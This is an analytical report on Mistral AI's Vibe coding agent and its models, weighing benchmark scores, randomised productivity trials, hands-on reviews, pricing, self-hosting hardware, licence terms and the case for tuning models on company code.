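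Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* compares the final version with other open-weight models on two recent coding benchmarks. FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the company Cognition, assesses whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change. Its tasks are private, so their solutions are less likely to have leaked into training data.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
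|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 41% | 19.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 21% | 17.3% |

Large 4 leads on both benchmarks, but by only 1 point on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 0.4 points on FrontierCode 2.0, so it is safer to call it one of the best open-weight coding models than the best. On the Coding Agent Index, a combined score by Artificial Analysis, it is about level with GLM-5.3 and uses 47% fewer tokens per task.

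The effect of the additional training is also less clear than Mistral suggests. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% in the preview to 41%, yet the Coding Agent Index went from 49.8% to 48%. The preview's index was the average of three tests:

(61.7 + 59.4 + 28.3) ÷ 3 = 49.8

A gain of 13 points on one of the tests should have raised the average by about 4 points, to 54%. Either the model did worse on the other tests or Artificial Analysis changed the index in the meantime. The second is plausible because Mistral took the preview scores from private runs before Artificial Analysis publicly launched its harness.

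Neither benchmark chart includes a closed model. Human judges who compared Large 4 with Claude Opus 5.5 preferred Opus 5.5. Maier reports that Large 4 ranked tenth of 23 models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which also covers work other than programming. He places it behind the leading Chinese open-weight models and the best closed ones.

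## Preference tests, field trials and reviews

Benchmarks measure how often a model's code passes tests, but not whether developers like the code or finish their work sooner with an agent. There is little evidence on either question for Vibe. Mistral reported one preference test, which covered only the model, and a few reviewers tried the product. All the productivity studies are about other companies' tools.

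### Human judges on Devstral 2

For the December 2025 launch, Mistral had an outside annotation company compare Devstral 2 with DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Devstral 2 won 42.8% of its comparisons with DeepSeek V3.2 and lost 28.6%. The other 28.6% were presumably ties. Without them, Devstral 2 won

42.8 ÷ (42.8 + 28.6) ≈ 60%

of the decided cases. It did worse against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mistral described as "significantly preferred" without giving percentages in the text.

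Mistral also did not state how many comparisons the judges made, and the 60% means little without that number. With 50 decided cases, the 95% margin would be about 14 points either way, so the two models could be equally good. Mistral would need about 100 decided cases, or 140 including ties, to make chance an unlikely explanation. It did not explain what the judges looked for or whether they knew which model had done the work.

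The judges' preferences match the benchmarks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the result against DeepSeek V3.2 is surprising because that model scored higher on all three coding benchmarks in Ollama's list. Judges may value things that benchmarks don't measure, such as readable code or small changes. The harness may also have helped Devstral 2, since all the tasks ran in Cline, another company's open-source coding agent, and Cline praised the model's reliable tool calling there in the launch post. Cline was a launch partner, so its praise is not independent, but a model that makes fewer faulty tool calls in one harness could well win there and lose elsewhere.

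The test ran Devstral 2 in Cline, which has its own tools and instructions, so it measures the model and not Vibe CLI. It is also weak evidence about the current product, whose default model is no longer Devstral 2.

### "Halve your PR cycle time"

In the same launch post, Mistral wrote that Vibe's "architecture-level reasoning" could "halve your PR cycle time". PR cycle time is usually the time from opening a pull request to merging it, including any wait for a reviewer. Mistral gave no measurements and did not describe a team that had achieved this.

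By June 2026, Mistral AI's product page still claimed the halving but no longer gave the earlier explanation. Under the heading "Ship 10x faster", it credited the halving to agents that handle "boilerplate, tests, and documentation". Halving the time would only make a team twice as fast. A preview version of the page from around March had come closest to offering data, with the line "50+ client projects show productivity gains in under six months", but Mistral did not give the size of those gains or say how they were measured.

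A company could test the claim by randomly assigning the agent to some developers or tasks, then comparing completion times. Researchers have run several such trials with other tools.

### Randomised trials

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

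Becker and colleagues measured the change in working time as

S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. At that rate, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the developers would estimate afterward that it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes.

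The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that. The times include changes made after a review but not the wait for the reviewer, so they are not quite the same as the cycle time in Mistral's claim.

Screen recordings and interviews gave some idea of the causes. Of 21 possible explanations, Becker and colleagues found evidence for five:

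- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their code very well, after an average of five years on the project.
- The projects were large and complex, with 1.1 million lines of code on average.
- The AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted less than 44% of it.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

Mistral aims Vibe at organisations with large, old codebases, where several of these conditions are common. A bank whose original programmers have retired would differ, because its current programmers would know the code less well. Becker and colleagues say their results do not rule out a large speedup for people working on unfamiliar code.

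In *How to Vibe Code*, published on Mistral's own learning site, Pachaar (2026) cites the trial but writes that "The tools aren't the issue" and blames the way developers use them. The trial offers little support for this. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. And unreliable output is a problem with the tool. Pachaar also mentions reductions of 50–80% in implementation time from writing a specification first, but does not name a study.

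#### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, developers from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
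| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while one was running, had trouble reporting how long a task took.

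The missing developers and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup was larger than its estimates. The most favourable end of the intervals, −38%, is smaller than a halving, but the trial doesn't rule out a halving for the keenest users.

#### Trials before and after

Trials of earlier tools had been more encouraging. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an assistant completed 26% more tasks (standard error 10.3 points, 95% interval about 6% to 46%). That assistant only suggested code as the developer typed and was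 not an agent.

A much larger trial took place in August 2026 at an IT services company in India. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees to work without AI, with GitHub Copilot limited to a small Claude model, or with Copilot and a choice of stronger models. Each participant had two blocks of seven programming tasks. One block gave the requirements as a formal specification, and the other as the transcript of an interview with a non-programmer colleague. The researchers expected AI to help less with the transcripts, but their registry entry does not include results yet. The comparison should show how much of an agent's value depends on someone first turning a vague wish into clear requirements, the problem Vibe's clarifying questions are meant to solve.

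### More pull requests, longer waits

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the tools most similar to Vibe, though not in a randomised trial. They followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They estimate that engineers who adopted one of these terminal agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted all four months.

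If pull requests stayed the same size and the engineers worked the same hours, 24% more pull requests means about 19% less time on each (1 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 0.81). Halving the time would have required 100% more pull requests. The engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who already produced more code were more likely to try Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore had to estimate what adopters would have done without the tools, which is less reliable than assigning the tools at random. But the engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding a terminal agent to existing AI tools.

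Wix, which makes software for building websites, examined its developers' GitHub activity and found that pull requests and commits were essentially flat among Cursor users.

More pull requests also mean more work for reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company with a "2x mandate", measures the total time a pull request takes, which Mistral promised to halve. It compares AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. After the mandate, the AI-authored ones took 22% longer. They did not go through more rounds of review, so faulty code is an unlikely reason for the delay; the company was producing pull requests faster than people could review them.

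These results are compatible, because a team can merge more pull requests even while each one takes longer, if more are open at once. If one team had both Microsoft's 24% increase and this company's 22% delay, it would have about 50% more pull requests open at any time (1.24 × 1.22 ≈ 1.51). For such a team, a faster coding agent would do little for cycle time unless reviewing also became faster. The company in the study eventually used AI for reviewing too. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

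Faster coding is less useful if the code is harder to maintain. Borg (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI, and others then developed the resulting code further without AI. The second group did not find the AI-assisted code significantly easier or harder to work with than code written without AI. The experiment covers only one round of changes to one application, so it does not show the effect of years of such changes.

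### What developers believe

The developers in METR's first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found a milder mismatch, with more positive results where researchers asked developers for their impressions than where they took objective measurements. Wittig and colleagues also counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, which makes the studies hard to compare.

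Part of the gap may come from what people do with the time they save. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. A developer might use an agent to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not have been worth a week of work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

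Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the respondents may be unusually interested in AI. METR examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could check the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Hands-on reviews

A product review is one person's impression, so it is weak evidence about productivity. It can show that the agent is able to complete a certain task, or that the setup has a particular fault, provided the reviewer describes what they did. Few reviewers of Vibe have done so:

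| Reviewer | What they tested | Coding task described |
|---|---|---|
| Willison | The first Vibe CLI, December 2025 | A Space Invaders game |
| heise online | The renamed Vibe and its CLI, May 2026 | None |
| TechRadar | Code mode in the cloud, July 2026 | A simple API integration |
| Brethof AI | Vibe CLI 3.0.1, October 2026 | None |

Willison used a one-sentence prompt to ask the first version for a browser game, and ScriptByAI reports that he thought Vibe "did OK". *TechRadar's Mistral Vibe review* covers several weeks of use on the Pro plan. The agent wrote and tested the API integration and prepared a draft pull request, though the reviewer had to give it further directions twice. The review does not name the model used in that session. It also describes `/teleport` as a two-way move without loss of context, which conflicts with Mistral's documentation, so its account of the coding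 session is better evidence than its list of features.

Brethof AI recommends version 3.0.1 and praises its approval modes and scripted runs. The testers used an unnamed cloud model through their own Ollama server, so their review covers the harness, not Mistral's models. Their main complaint about setup was having to write the configuration file by hand, because the setup wizard offered only a Mistral login or a key. In May, heise online had written that the CLI always asks before editing files, which was true until Mistral changed the default.

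None of these reviewers tested version 2.0 in the terminal as it was in January. DataCamp, an online training company, reviewed 2.0 inside Le Chat, so its review is limited evidence about subagents in the terminal.

The most detailed account from the Devstral 2 period is Pachaar's demonstration on Mistral's learning site, from April. Vibe plans a "delete account" feature for a small task management program, then adds it with approval at each step. A subagent, presumably a custom one because the built-in subagent could not edit files, reviews the changed files, fixes the problems it finds and runs the tests. The slash command `ship-pr` then creates the pull request. The demonstration shows that subagents and slash commands can work together on a real change, but Pachaar reports no failed attempts or timings, and Mistral had an obvious interest in a smooth result.

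All three coding tasks were small, and two started from scratch. Becker and colleagues thought AI was more likely to save time on small new projects than on the mature ones in their trial. No reviewer tested Vibe on a large, old codebase, although Mistral sells it mainly for work on such code.

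## Prices, licences and running costs

Vibe users can pay a flat monthly fee that includes a usage allowance, or pay per token through the API. A company can also run the model on its own hardware, but the licence for Devstral 2 depends on the company's size.

### The terms in January and later in 2026

VentureBeat reported most of the January terms, and the news site NeuronFeed added that users could bring their own API keys.

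| Way to use Vibe 2.0 | Price in January 2026 | What the user got |
|---|---|---|
| Le Chat Pro | $14.99 a month | Vibe CLI with Devstral 2, up to an allowance |
| Le Chat Pro for students | Half price, about $7.50 | The same |
| Le Chat Team | $24.99 per seat a month | The same, plus joint billing, admin controls and priority support |
| Pay-as-you-go | API rates | Use beyond a plan's allowance |
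| Own API key | API rates | Vibe CLI without a subscription |
| Experiment plan | Free | API use for testing and prototyping |

Devstral 2 cost $0.40 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens through the API. Devstral Small 2 cost $0.10 and $0.30.

The main subscription prices have not changed since. Mistral AI's *Pricing* still lists Pro at $14.99 and Team at $24.99, both before tax, while students now pay $5.99, a 60% discount. Reports in euros differ because of tax. In May, The Decoder gave €14.99 and €24.99, while heise online's *Mistral's chatbot is now called "Vibe" and gains new capabilities* gave €17.99 and €29.99, the same prices with 20% VAT. Team cost €19.99 before tax with annual billing.

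The contents of the plans have changed more. The free plan now includes a limited number of coding sessions. According to Mistral AI's *Subscription*, each plan has one monthly allowance shared by Vibe Code, the API and Studio. Once a customer uses it up, Mistral bills further use per token if pay-as-you-go is on. Otherwise the agent may stop working until the next billing period. The paid plans also include monthly API credits, apparently $25.50 for Pro and $15 for students. Mistral still offered the Experiment plan in May, but its current documentation instead describes a "Free mode", in which new accounts can create API keys and use them within limits.

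Mistral does not publish how much coding any of these plans covers, and advertises Pro only with "all-day coding". It promises up to six times as many chat messages and up to five times as many web searches as on the free plan, but gives no figure for the free plan. Mistral AI's *What is the difference between le Chat Free, Pro, Team, and Enterprise?*, a help page from before the renaming, calls the limits "indicative" and subject to change. In May, heise online criticised the lack of exact numbers and found that Team had almost the same usage quotas as Pro, so the extra $10 per seat mainly buys storage and administration.

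According to Mistral AI's *Usage and limits*, customers can see their consumption and API rate limits in the admin panel, but only once they have an account. A developer therefore can't calculate before signing up whether Pro's usage allowance will last the month. An administrator can cap the monthly bill for the whole organisation or for one team, but Mistral may suspend API access for everyone if the organisation reaches its overall cap.

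### What one session costs

Consider a session with 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. If the opening text has 8,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000, as in the earlier example, the input reaches about 2 million tokens after 56 rounds, although the conversation itself never exceeds 65,000 tokens. With Devstral 2 at the January rates, the session costs

(2,000,000 × $0.40 + 50,000 × $2.00) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.80 + $0.10 = $0.90

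The same session would cost quite different amounts with the models that replaced Devstral 2 in Vibe:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.22 |
| Devstral 2 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $0.90 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $3.38 |
| Mistral Large 4 | $0.70 | $2.10 | $1.51 |

The price of Medium 3.5 comes from Mistral AI's summer 2026 API price list, also titled *Pricing*. When Mistral made this model the default at the end of April, the price for users who paid by the token rose to 3.75 times its previous level, while subscribers' monthly fee stayed the same. Whether subscribers' token allowance shrank is unknown. The price then fell by more than half with Large 4. Mistral AI had set list prices of $1.36 and $4.18 for the October preview but charged half of that, and the price after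 the release of the weights is nearly the same as the discounted one. Mistral's summer list no longer included Devstral 2, but ModelIndex.ai's *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) still showed it at $0.40 and $2.00 on 7 October.

In January, a developer who ran at least 17 of the $0.90 sessions a month, less than one per working day, would have saved money by subscribing to Pro, if the allowance covered them. At Large 4's token prices, ten sessions a month are enough. The $25.50 in API credits would pay for about 17 sessions with Large 4, so a developer who uses all the credits gets back more than the subscription costs.

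### Is Devstral 2 seven times cheaper?

In December 2025, Mistral advertised Devstral 2 as "up to 7x more cost-efficient than Claude Sonnet at real-world tasks". It did not specify which version of Claude Sonnet or which tasks.

Token prices alone are enough to explain such a number. APIpulse's *Mistral AI API Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 4 at $3 for input and $15 for output, and Anthropic kept these prices for Sonnet 4.5. Both prices are exactly 7.5 times Devstral 2's, so the ratio holds for any mix of input and output. The example session would cost $6.75 with Claude. SiliconANGLE (2025) also attributed the claim to the difference in list prices, though it named the older Sonnet 3.5.

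But a cheap attempt that fails is not a finished task. If a developer repeats each task until it succeeds, and every attempt has the same cost and the same chance of success, then

cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

On SWE-bench Verified, Devstral 2 solved 72.2% of the issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2%. The costs per finished task are therefore about $1.25 ($0.90 ÷ 0.722) and $8.74 ($6.75 ÷ 0.772), a ratio of 7.0. Mistral may have arrived at its "7x" this way, though it published no calculation. The result assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which Mistral did not show.

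Retries are probably less useful than the formula implies. Some tasks are likely to be too hard for a model however many attempts it makes, and each retry on them wastes money.

The developer's own time changes the comparison much more. Suppose that somebody who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt, which adds $10 to its cost:

| | Devstral 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
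| One session at list price | $0.90 | $6.75 | 7.5 |
| Per finished task, at the SWE-bench success rates | $1.25 | $8.74 | 7.0 |
| The same, with $10 of checking per attempt | $15.10 | $21.70 | 1.4 |
| Harder tasks with checking, if the models succeed 30% and 60% of the time | $36.33 | $27.92 | 0.8 |

The success rates in the last row are invented, but they show how the cheaper model can end up costing more. VentureBeat (2025) reports that Devstral 2 lost 53.1% of its comparisons with Sonnet 4.5 in Mistral's test with human judges.

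#### Caching

When a request starts with the same tokens as an earlier one, a provider can reuse its stored calculations and charge less for those tokens. Coding agents benefit a great deal from this, since only about 3% of the input tokens in the 56-round session are new. Compaction interrupts the saving because the provider has not processed the new summary before.

If a provider recognises 90% of the input as repeated and charges a tenth of the normal price for it, the session costs $0.25 instead of $0.90 with Devstral 2, and $1.89 instead of $6.75 with Claude. Claude still costs 7.5 times as much if both models get the discount, but only 2.1 times as much if Claude alone gets it. Mistral announced no separate price for cached input when it launched Devstral 2, so its price list doesn't show how large the advantage was in January. Mistral now advertises up to 90% off cached input, and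 charges $0.07 per million cached tokens for Large 4. With the same 90% of repeated input, a Large 4 session would cost $0.37.

#### Measured cost per task

In his article on the release of Large 4's weights, Cornelißen reports that a task in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index costs $2.06 on average with Large 4, $5.01 with GLM-5.3 and $0.60 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On Artificial Analysis' coding tasks, Large 4 needs 47% fewer tokens than GLM-5.3, so it would cost roughly half as much at equal token prices. Large 4 is still more than three times as expensive per task on the Intelligence Index as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also scores higher on it.

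### Hardware for running the models

Mistral AI's *Keep shipping*, its product page for coding, offers self-hosting as an alternative to Mistral's own cloud and the major cloud providers. An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so the minimum of four for Devstral 2 provides 320 GB. The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes for each one:

- at 16 bits (2 bytes): 123 billion × 2 = 246 GB
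- at 8 bits (1 byte): 123 billion × 1 = 123 GB

Three H100s have 240 GB of memory in total, slightly too little for the 16-bit weights. The 8-bit weights would fit on two, and VentureBeat reported that the model also supports 4-bit weights, which take up about 62 GB. Using fewer bits makes the parameters less precise, which can lower output quality.

The weights are only part of the requirement. For each token in a conversation, the model stores intermediate results called keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again. If Devstral 2 stores 1,024 numbers of each kind in each of its 88 layers, which fits the size of its attention part, then at 16 bits a token takes up

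2 × 1,024 × 88 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.36 MB

and a full context window of 256,000 tokens takes up about 92 GB. Four H100s with 16-bit weights have only 74 GB left, enough for about 205,000 tokens shared among all the developers on the server. With 8-bit weights they have 197 GB left, enough for two full windows. A team that often works with long conversations would thus need the smaller weights or more than the minimum hardware.

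Such a server saves money only with heavy use. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, four cost $5,840 for a 730-hour month, about as much as 6,500 of the $0.90 sessions. A team of 30 would have to run about ten sessions per person every working day to break even, and the server would have to handle that load. For most teams, the reason to self-host is therefore control over their code rather than savings.

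Devstral Small 2 is far less demanding. Its weights take up 48 GB at 16 bits, 24 GB at 8 bits and 12 GB at 4 bits, so a graphics card with 24 GB can hold the 4-bit version and a fairly long conversation. Mistral says the model also runs on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, but doesn't say how fast.

Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, which take up 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors and the compressed version needs four GB300s, according to the documentation of SGLang, a program for running language models. Cornelißen cites this documentation by way of The Decoder. A company that bought four H100s in January to run Devstral 2 can't run Large 4, Vibe's newest model, on the same machine.

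### Who may use the weights

Vibe CLI and Devstral Small 2 are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use by companies of any size. Devstral 2 is under Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which grants the broad permissions of the open-source MIT licence except to companies whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. That is equivalent to $240 million a year, so the limit affects many medium-sized firms as well as large ones.

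A company above the revenue limit is "not authorized to exercise any rights under this license", so it cannot sell Devstral 2, use it internally or even try it on its own server. The limit applies to total revenue, whether or not the company earns anything with the model. The same rule covers fine-tuned versions, including those made by third parties. Such a company can ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse, or use the model through Mistral's hosted service.

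The limit also applies to the revenue of a user's employer. Under a literal reading, an engineer at a large company is therefore not allowed to run Devstral 2 at home for a hobby project. Because only the preceding month's revenue counts, a retailer with $30 million in December and $15 million in other months would lose its rights in January and regain them in February. It is unclear from the text whether a small subsidiary has to count its parent company's revenue.

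Willison called it a "janky license". Another developer, quoted by VentureBeat, considered the name "modified MIT" misleading and described the text as "a proprietary license with MIT-like attribution requirements". The criticism is fair, since the usual definition of open source does not allow a licence to exclude users by size. The restriction also weakens Mistral's offer to the large organisations it wanted to use Vibe. They could run Vibe CLI freely, but needed a contract to run its default model on their own servers. Without one, they could use Vibe CLI with Devstral Small 2, which scored only 4.2 percentage points lower on SWE-bench.

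The successor models have different terms:

| Software or model | Licence | Who needs separate permission |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe CLI | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Devstral Small 2 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Devstral 2 | Modified MIT | Companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Mistral Small 4 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT | Depends on the modification |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Companies that sell access to hosted models |

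ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, gives only the name of Medium 3.5's licence. The name doesn't guarantee that the revenue limit is the same as Devstral 2's, so a company should read the licence file that comes with the weights.

Large 4's licence has no revenue limit, but according to Cornelißen, it requires a separate agreement for every commercial use by a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business or has an affiliate that does. Such a business gives customers access to a model through an API or hosted endpoint, with significant control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The licence allows building Large 4 into a fixed function of another product, but does not define how freely customers may write their own prompts before the product counts as model hosting.

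The change gives some large companies more freedom and some small ones less. A bank with $500 million in monthly revenue needed Mistral's permission to run Devstral 2, but can run Large 4 for its own programmers without it. A small hosting firm with $1 million in monthly revenue could offer Devstral 2 to its customers without permission, but needs it to offer Large 4.

The licence summary in the FAQ on Mistral's pricing page can confuse buyers. Mistral describes open-weight models such as Mistral 7B as "Apache 2.0 licensed for research/individual use" and says that commercial deployments require a Mistral licence. Apache 2.0 contains no such restriction, so a company can rely on the licence itself for Devstral Small 2 and Mistral Small 4.

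## The case for enterprise use

Mistral recommends its models to banks, manufacturers and defence contractors, although human judges preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Devstral 2 in Mistral's own test. Mistral argues that a model trained on a company's own code may serve that company better than a stronger model that wasn't.

At the January launch, Lacroix told VentureBeat that large companies have built up their code over many years and that their codebases "haven't seen the web". These codebases may depend on large internal libraries or on domain-specific languages, programming languages for one kind of work, such as describing a bank's trades. Language models learn to program mainly from public code, so their training has included few or no examples of these libraries and languages.

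A large codebase also won't fit in the model's context window. At ten tokens per line, 10 million lines of code contain 100 million tokens, about 390 times Devstral 2's context window, but the model could be trained further on nearly all of the code.

Lacroix considered it more important for a company to own its model and decide where its data goes than to run the model on its own premises. He argued that a customised model would then become an asset and a "competitive advantage". But under Devstral 2's licence, a large company still needs Mistral's permission to run the model it has paid to customise.

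### What the paid services involve

Mistral offers further training on internal code, reinforcement learning in a customer's own environment, and migration of old codebases. According to Mistral AI's product page, *Vibe for Code*, customers can fine-tune Mistral Medium, Devstral or Codestral, the company's code-completion model, with help from Mistral's engineers. Deutscher (2026), in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*, describes Mistral Forge, a cloud service for making custom models and generating artificial training data. Mistral's product page gives no minimum amount of data and no price for the training, but the methods themselves have some requirements.

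To fine-tune the model, a company needs examples that pair a task with a good solution. A bank could take old tickets and the code changes that resolved them, remove passwords and customer data, and discard changes it later reversed. It would set aside the most recent tickets as a test and train the model on the rest. Fine-tuning has helped only if the tuned model does better than the original on the recent tickets.

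Continued pre-training needs no such pairs. The model learns to predict the next token in whole code files and manuals, as it did in its original training. This suits a company with a lot of code but few usable tickets. The model may lose some of its general ability, so the company also has to test it on ordinary programming tasks. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026), an account of such work at Google, recommends starting from an existing general model to preserve its reasoning. It also describes how quickly Google's internal code changes, which makes a customised model gradually go out of date.

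A company with good manuals but little code can create training examples from them. McKenna, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for Excel formulas in *Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages*. They gave the documentation to a strong "teacher" model, which wrote demonstrations of each function, and then fine-tuned other models on those demonstrations. But if the teacher is hosted by another company, the company using it has to send its internal documentation to that host.

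Reinforcement learning requires a working copy of the customer's software in which the model can attempt tasks thousands of times. An automatic check, usually a set of tests, scores each attempt, but old codebases often have few tests. In the rounding example, if no test covers loyalty points, a model that wrongly changes both functions would get the same reward as one that changes only `to_cents`, and training could reinforce the mistake.

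A migration translates old code into a modern language. Before changing anything, the team records what the old system does with many real inputs. The agent then translates one part at a time, and the team runs the old and new versions side by side and investigates every difference. Mistral AI promises "Whole-codebase translation without losing business logic", but its page includes no results from a migration. Business logic is often undocumented, so if an old program rounds loyalty points down on purpose, a recorded example or a long-serving employee may be the only way to find out.

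| Service | Data | Tests | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Tasks paired with good solutions | Recent tasks kept out of the training | Retraining as the code changes |
| Continued pre-training | Large amounts of code and documentation | Internal tasks and general programming tasks | The same |
| Reinforcement learning | Many tasks in a working copy of the software | Automatic checks that catch wrong solutions | Maintaining the environment and its checks |
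| Migration | The old code and records of its behaviour | Comparison of old and new outputs | Maintaining the new code |

A new base model creates further work for customers who have tuned the old one. When Mistral replaced Devstral 2 in Vibe, tuned copies of Devstral 2 did not gain the new model's improvements. A customer who wanted those improvements as well as their own tuning would have had to repeat the training and testing.

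### Does tuning beat a stronger model?

The clearest support for Mistral's argument comes from *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns FORM, a symbolic mathematics language that few programmers use. A model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 4,633 verified examples, beat a general model with 756 billion by more than 20 percentage points, even though the general model was given 6,000 characters of notes on FORM's syntax.

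Those notes are about 1,500 tokens long, less than 1% of Devstral 2's context window. A coding agent could read the full manual and dozens of existing programs. Each model also had only one attempt per task, whereas an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. The researchers did not test any closed models, partly because of the cost.

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) comes closer to the choice a company faces. It compares ways to teach models two programming languages that were missing from their training data. With the same model, continued pre-training worked best, followed by fine-tuning, then putting examples or documentation in the prompt. Examples and documentation helped much less on hard tasks than on easy ones. But in MoonBit, one of the two languages, OpenAI's o3-mini with help in the prompt did slightly better than a fine-tuned Qwen 3 model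 with 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's current models are far stronger than o3-mini, which it released in January 2025, so the same comparison today might favour the general model by more.

The starting model also affects how much tuning helps. In *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026), fine-tuning small models gave the most consistent gains but took the most preparation. DeepSeekCoder, the stronger of two models, generally benefited more from examples in the prompt, while StarCoder gained more from tuning. If that pattern holds for larger models, tuning will become less valuable as general models improve.

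Most private code, however, is written in public languages. A bank's Java programs may use hundreds of internal functions, but any coding model has been trained on Java. Its training data wouldn't include the bank's functions, though an agent can often look them up by searching the project.

*Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) tested models on two private codebases with thousands of files. Fine-tuned models did better than both untuned models and models given relevant extracts through retrieval, an automatic search for related text. They beat retrieval even when both methods used the same information, although retrieval had done better in an earlier comparison. The task was code completion, in which a model continues what a programmer is typing. A completion model has to respond at once, while an agent like Vibe can spend several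 minutes looking for the right file.

Outside programming, retrieval has done better than fine-tuning. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) compared the two methods for questions about a company's technical information. Retrieval cost the most to run but the least overall, because employees spent less time checking and correcting answers. With retrieval, small open models also matched large closed ones on questions from the car industry. These results support Mistral's case for open models, but not its case for training them on each customer's data.

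The research therefore supports Mistral's argument well for private languages and less well for old code in common ones. None of these studies compares a tuned Mistral model with a current closed model that can search the same codebase and run its tests. Before paying for training, a company could run an untuned Mistral model and a closed model in the same harness on, say, 100 recently resolved tickets from a part of its codebase that it is willing to share. If the closed model resolves 20 more tickets, tuning would have to raise the Mistral model's total by more than 20 to be worthwhile on quality alone.

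### Other ways to keep control

Companies that want to protect their code have options other than Mistral. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. A company that already keeps its code with one of these providers can use a closed model there under its existing contract and access controls, without a separate account with the model's developer. But the company can't download the weights, and the provider can withdraw the model.

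Some of Mistral's customers accept a similar compromise. According to a statement in Mistral AI's *Build Enterprise Agents, Workflows & Apps in Mistral Studio*, the Spanish bank ABANCA runs Mistral Studio in its own cloud environment, but Mistral runs the model. BNP Paribas reports that it runs Studio on infrastructure that is entirely its own. Both banks describe their arrangement as a way to keep control.

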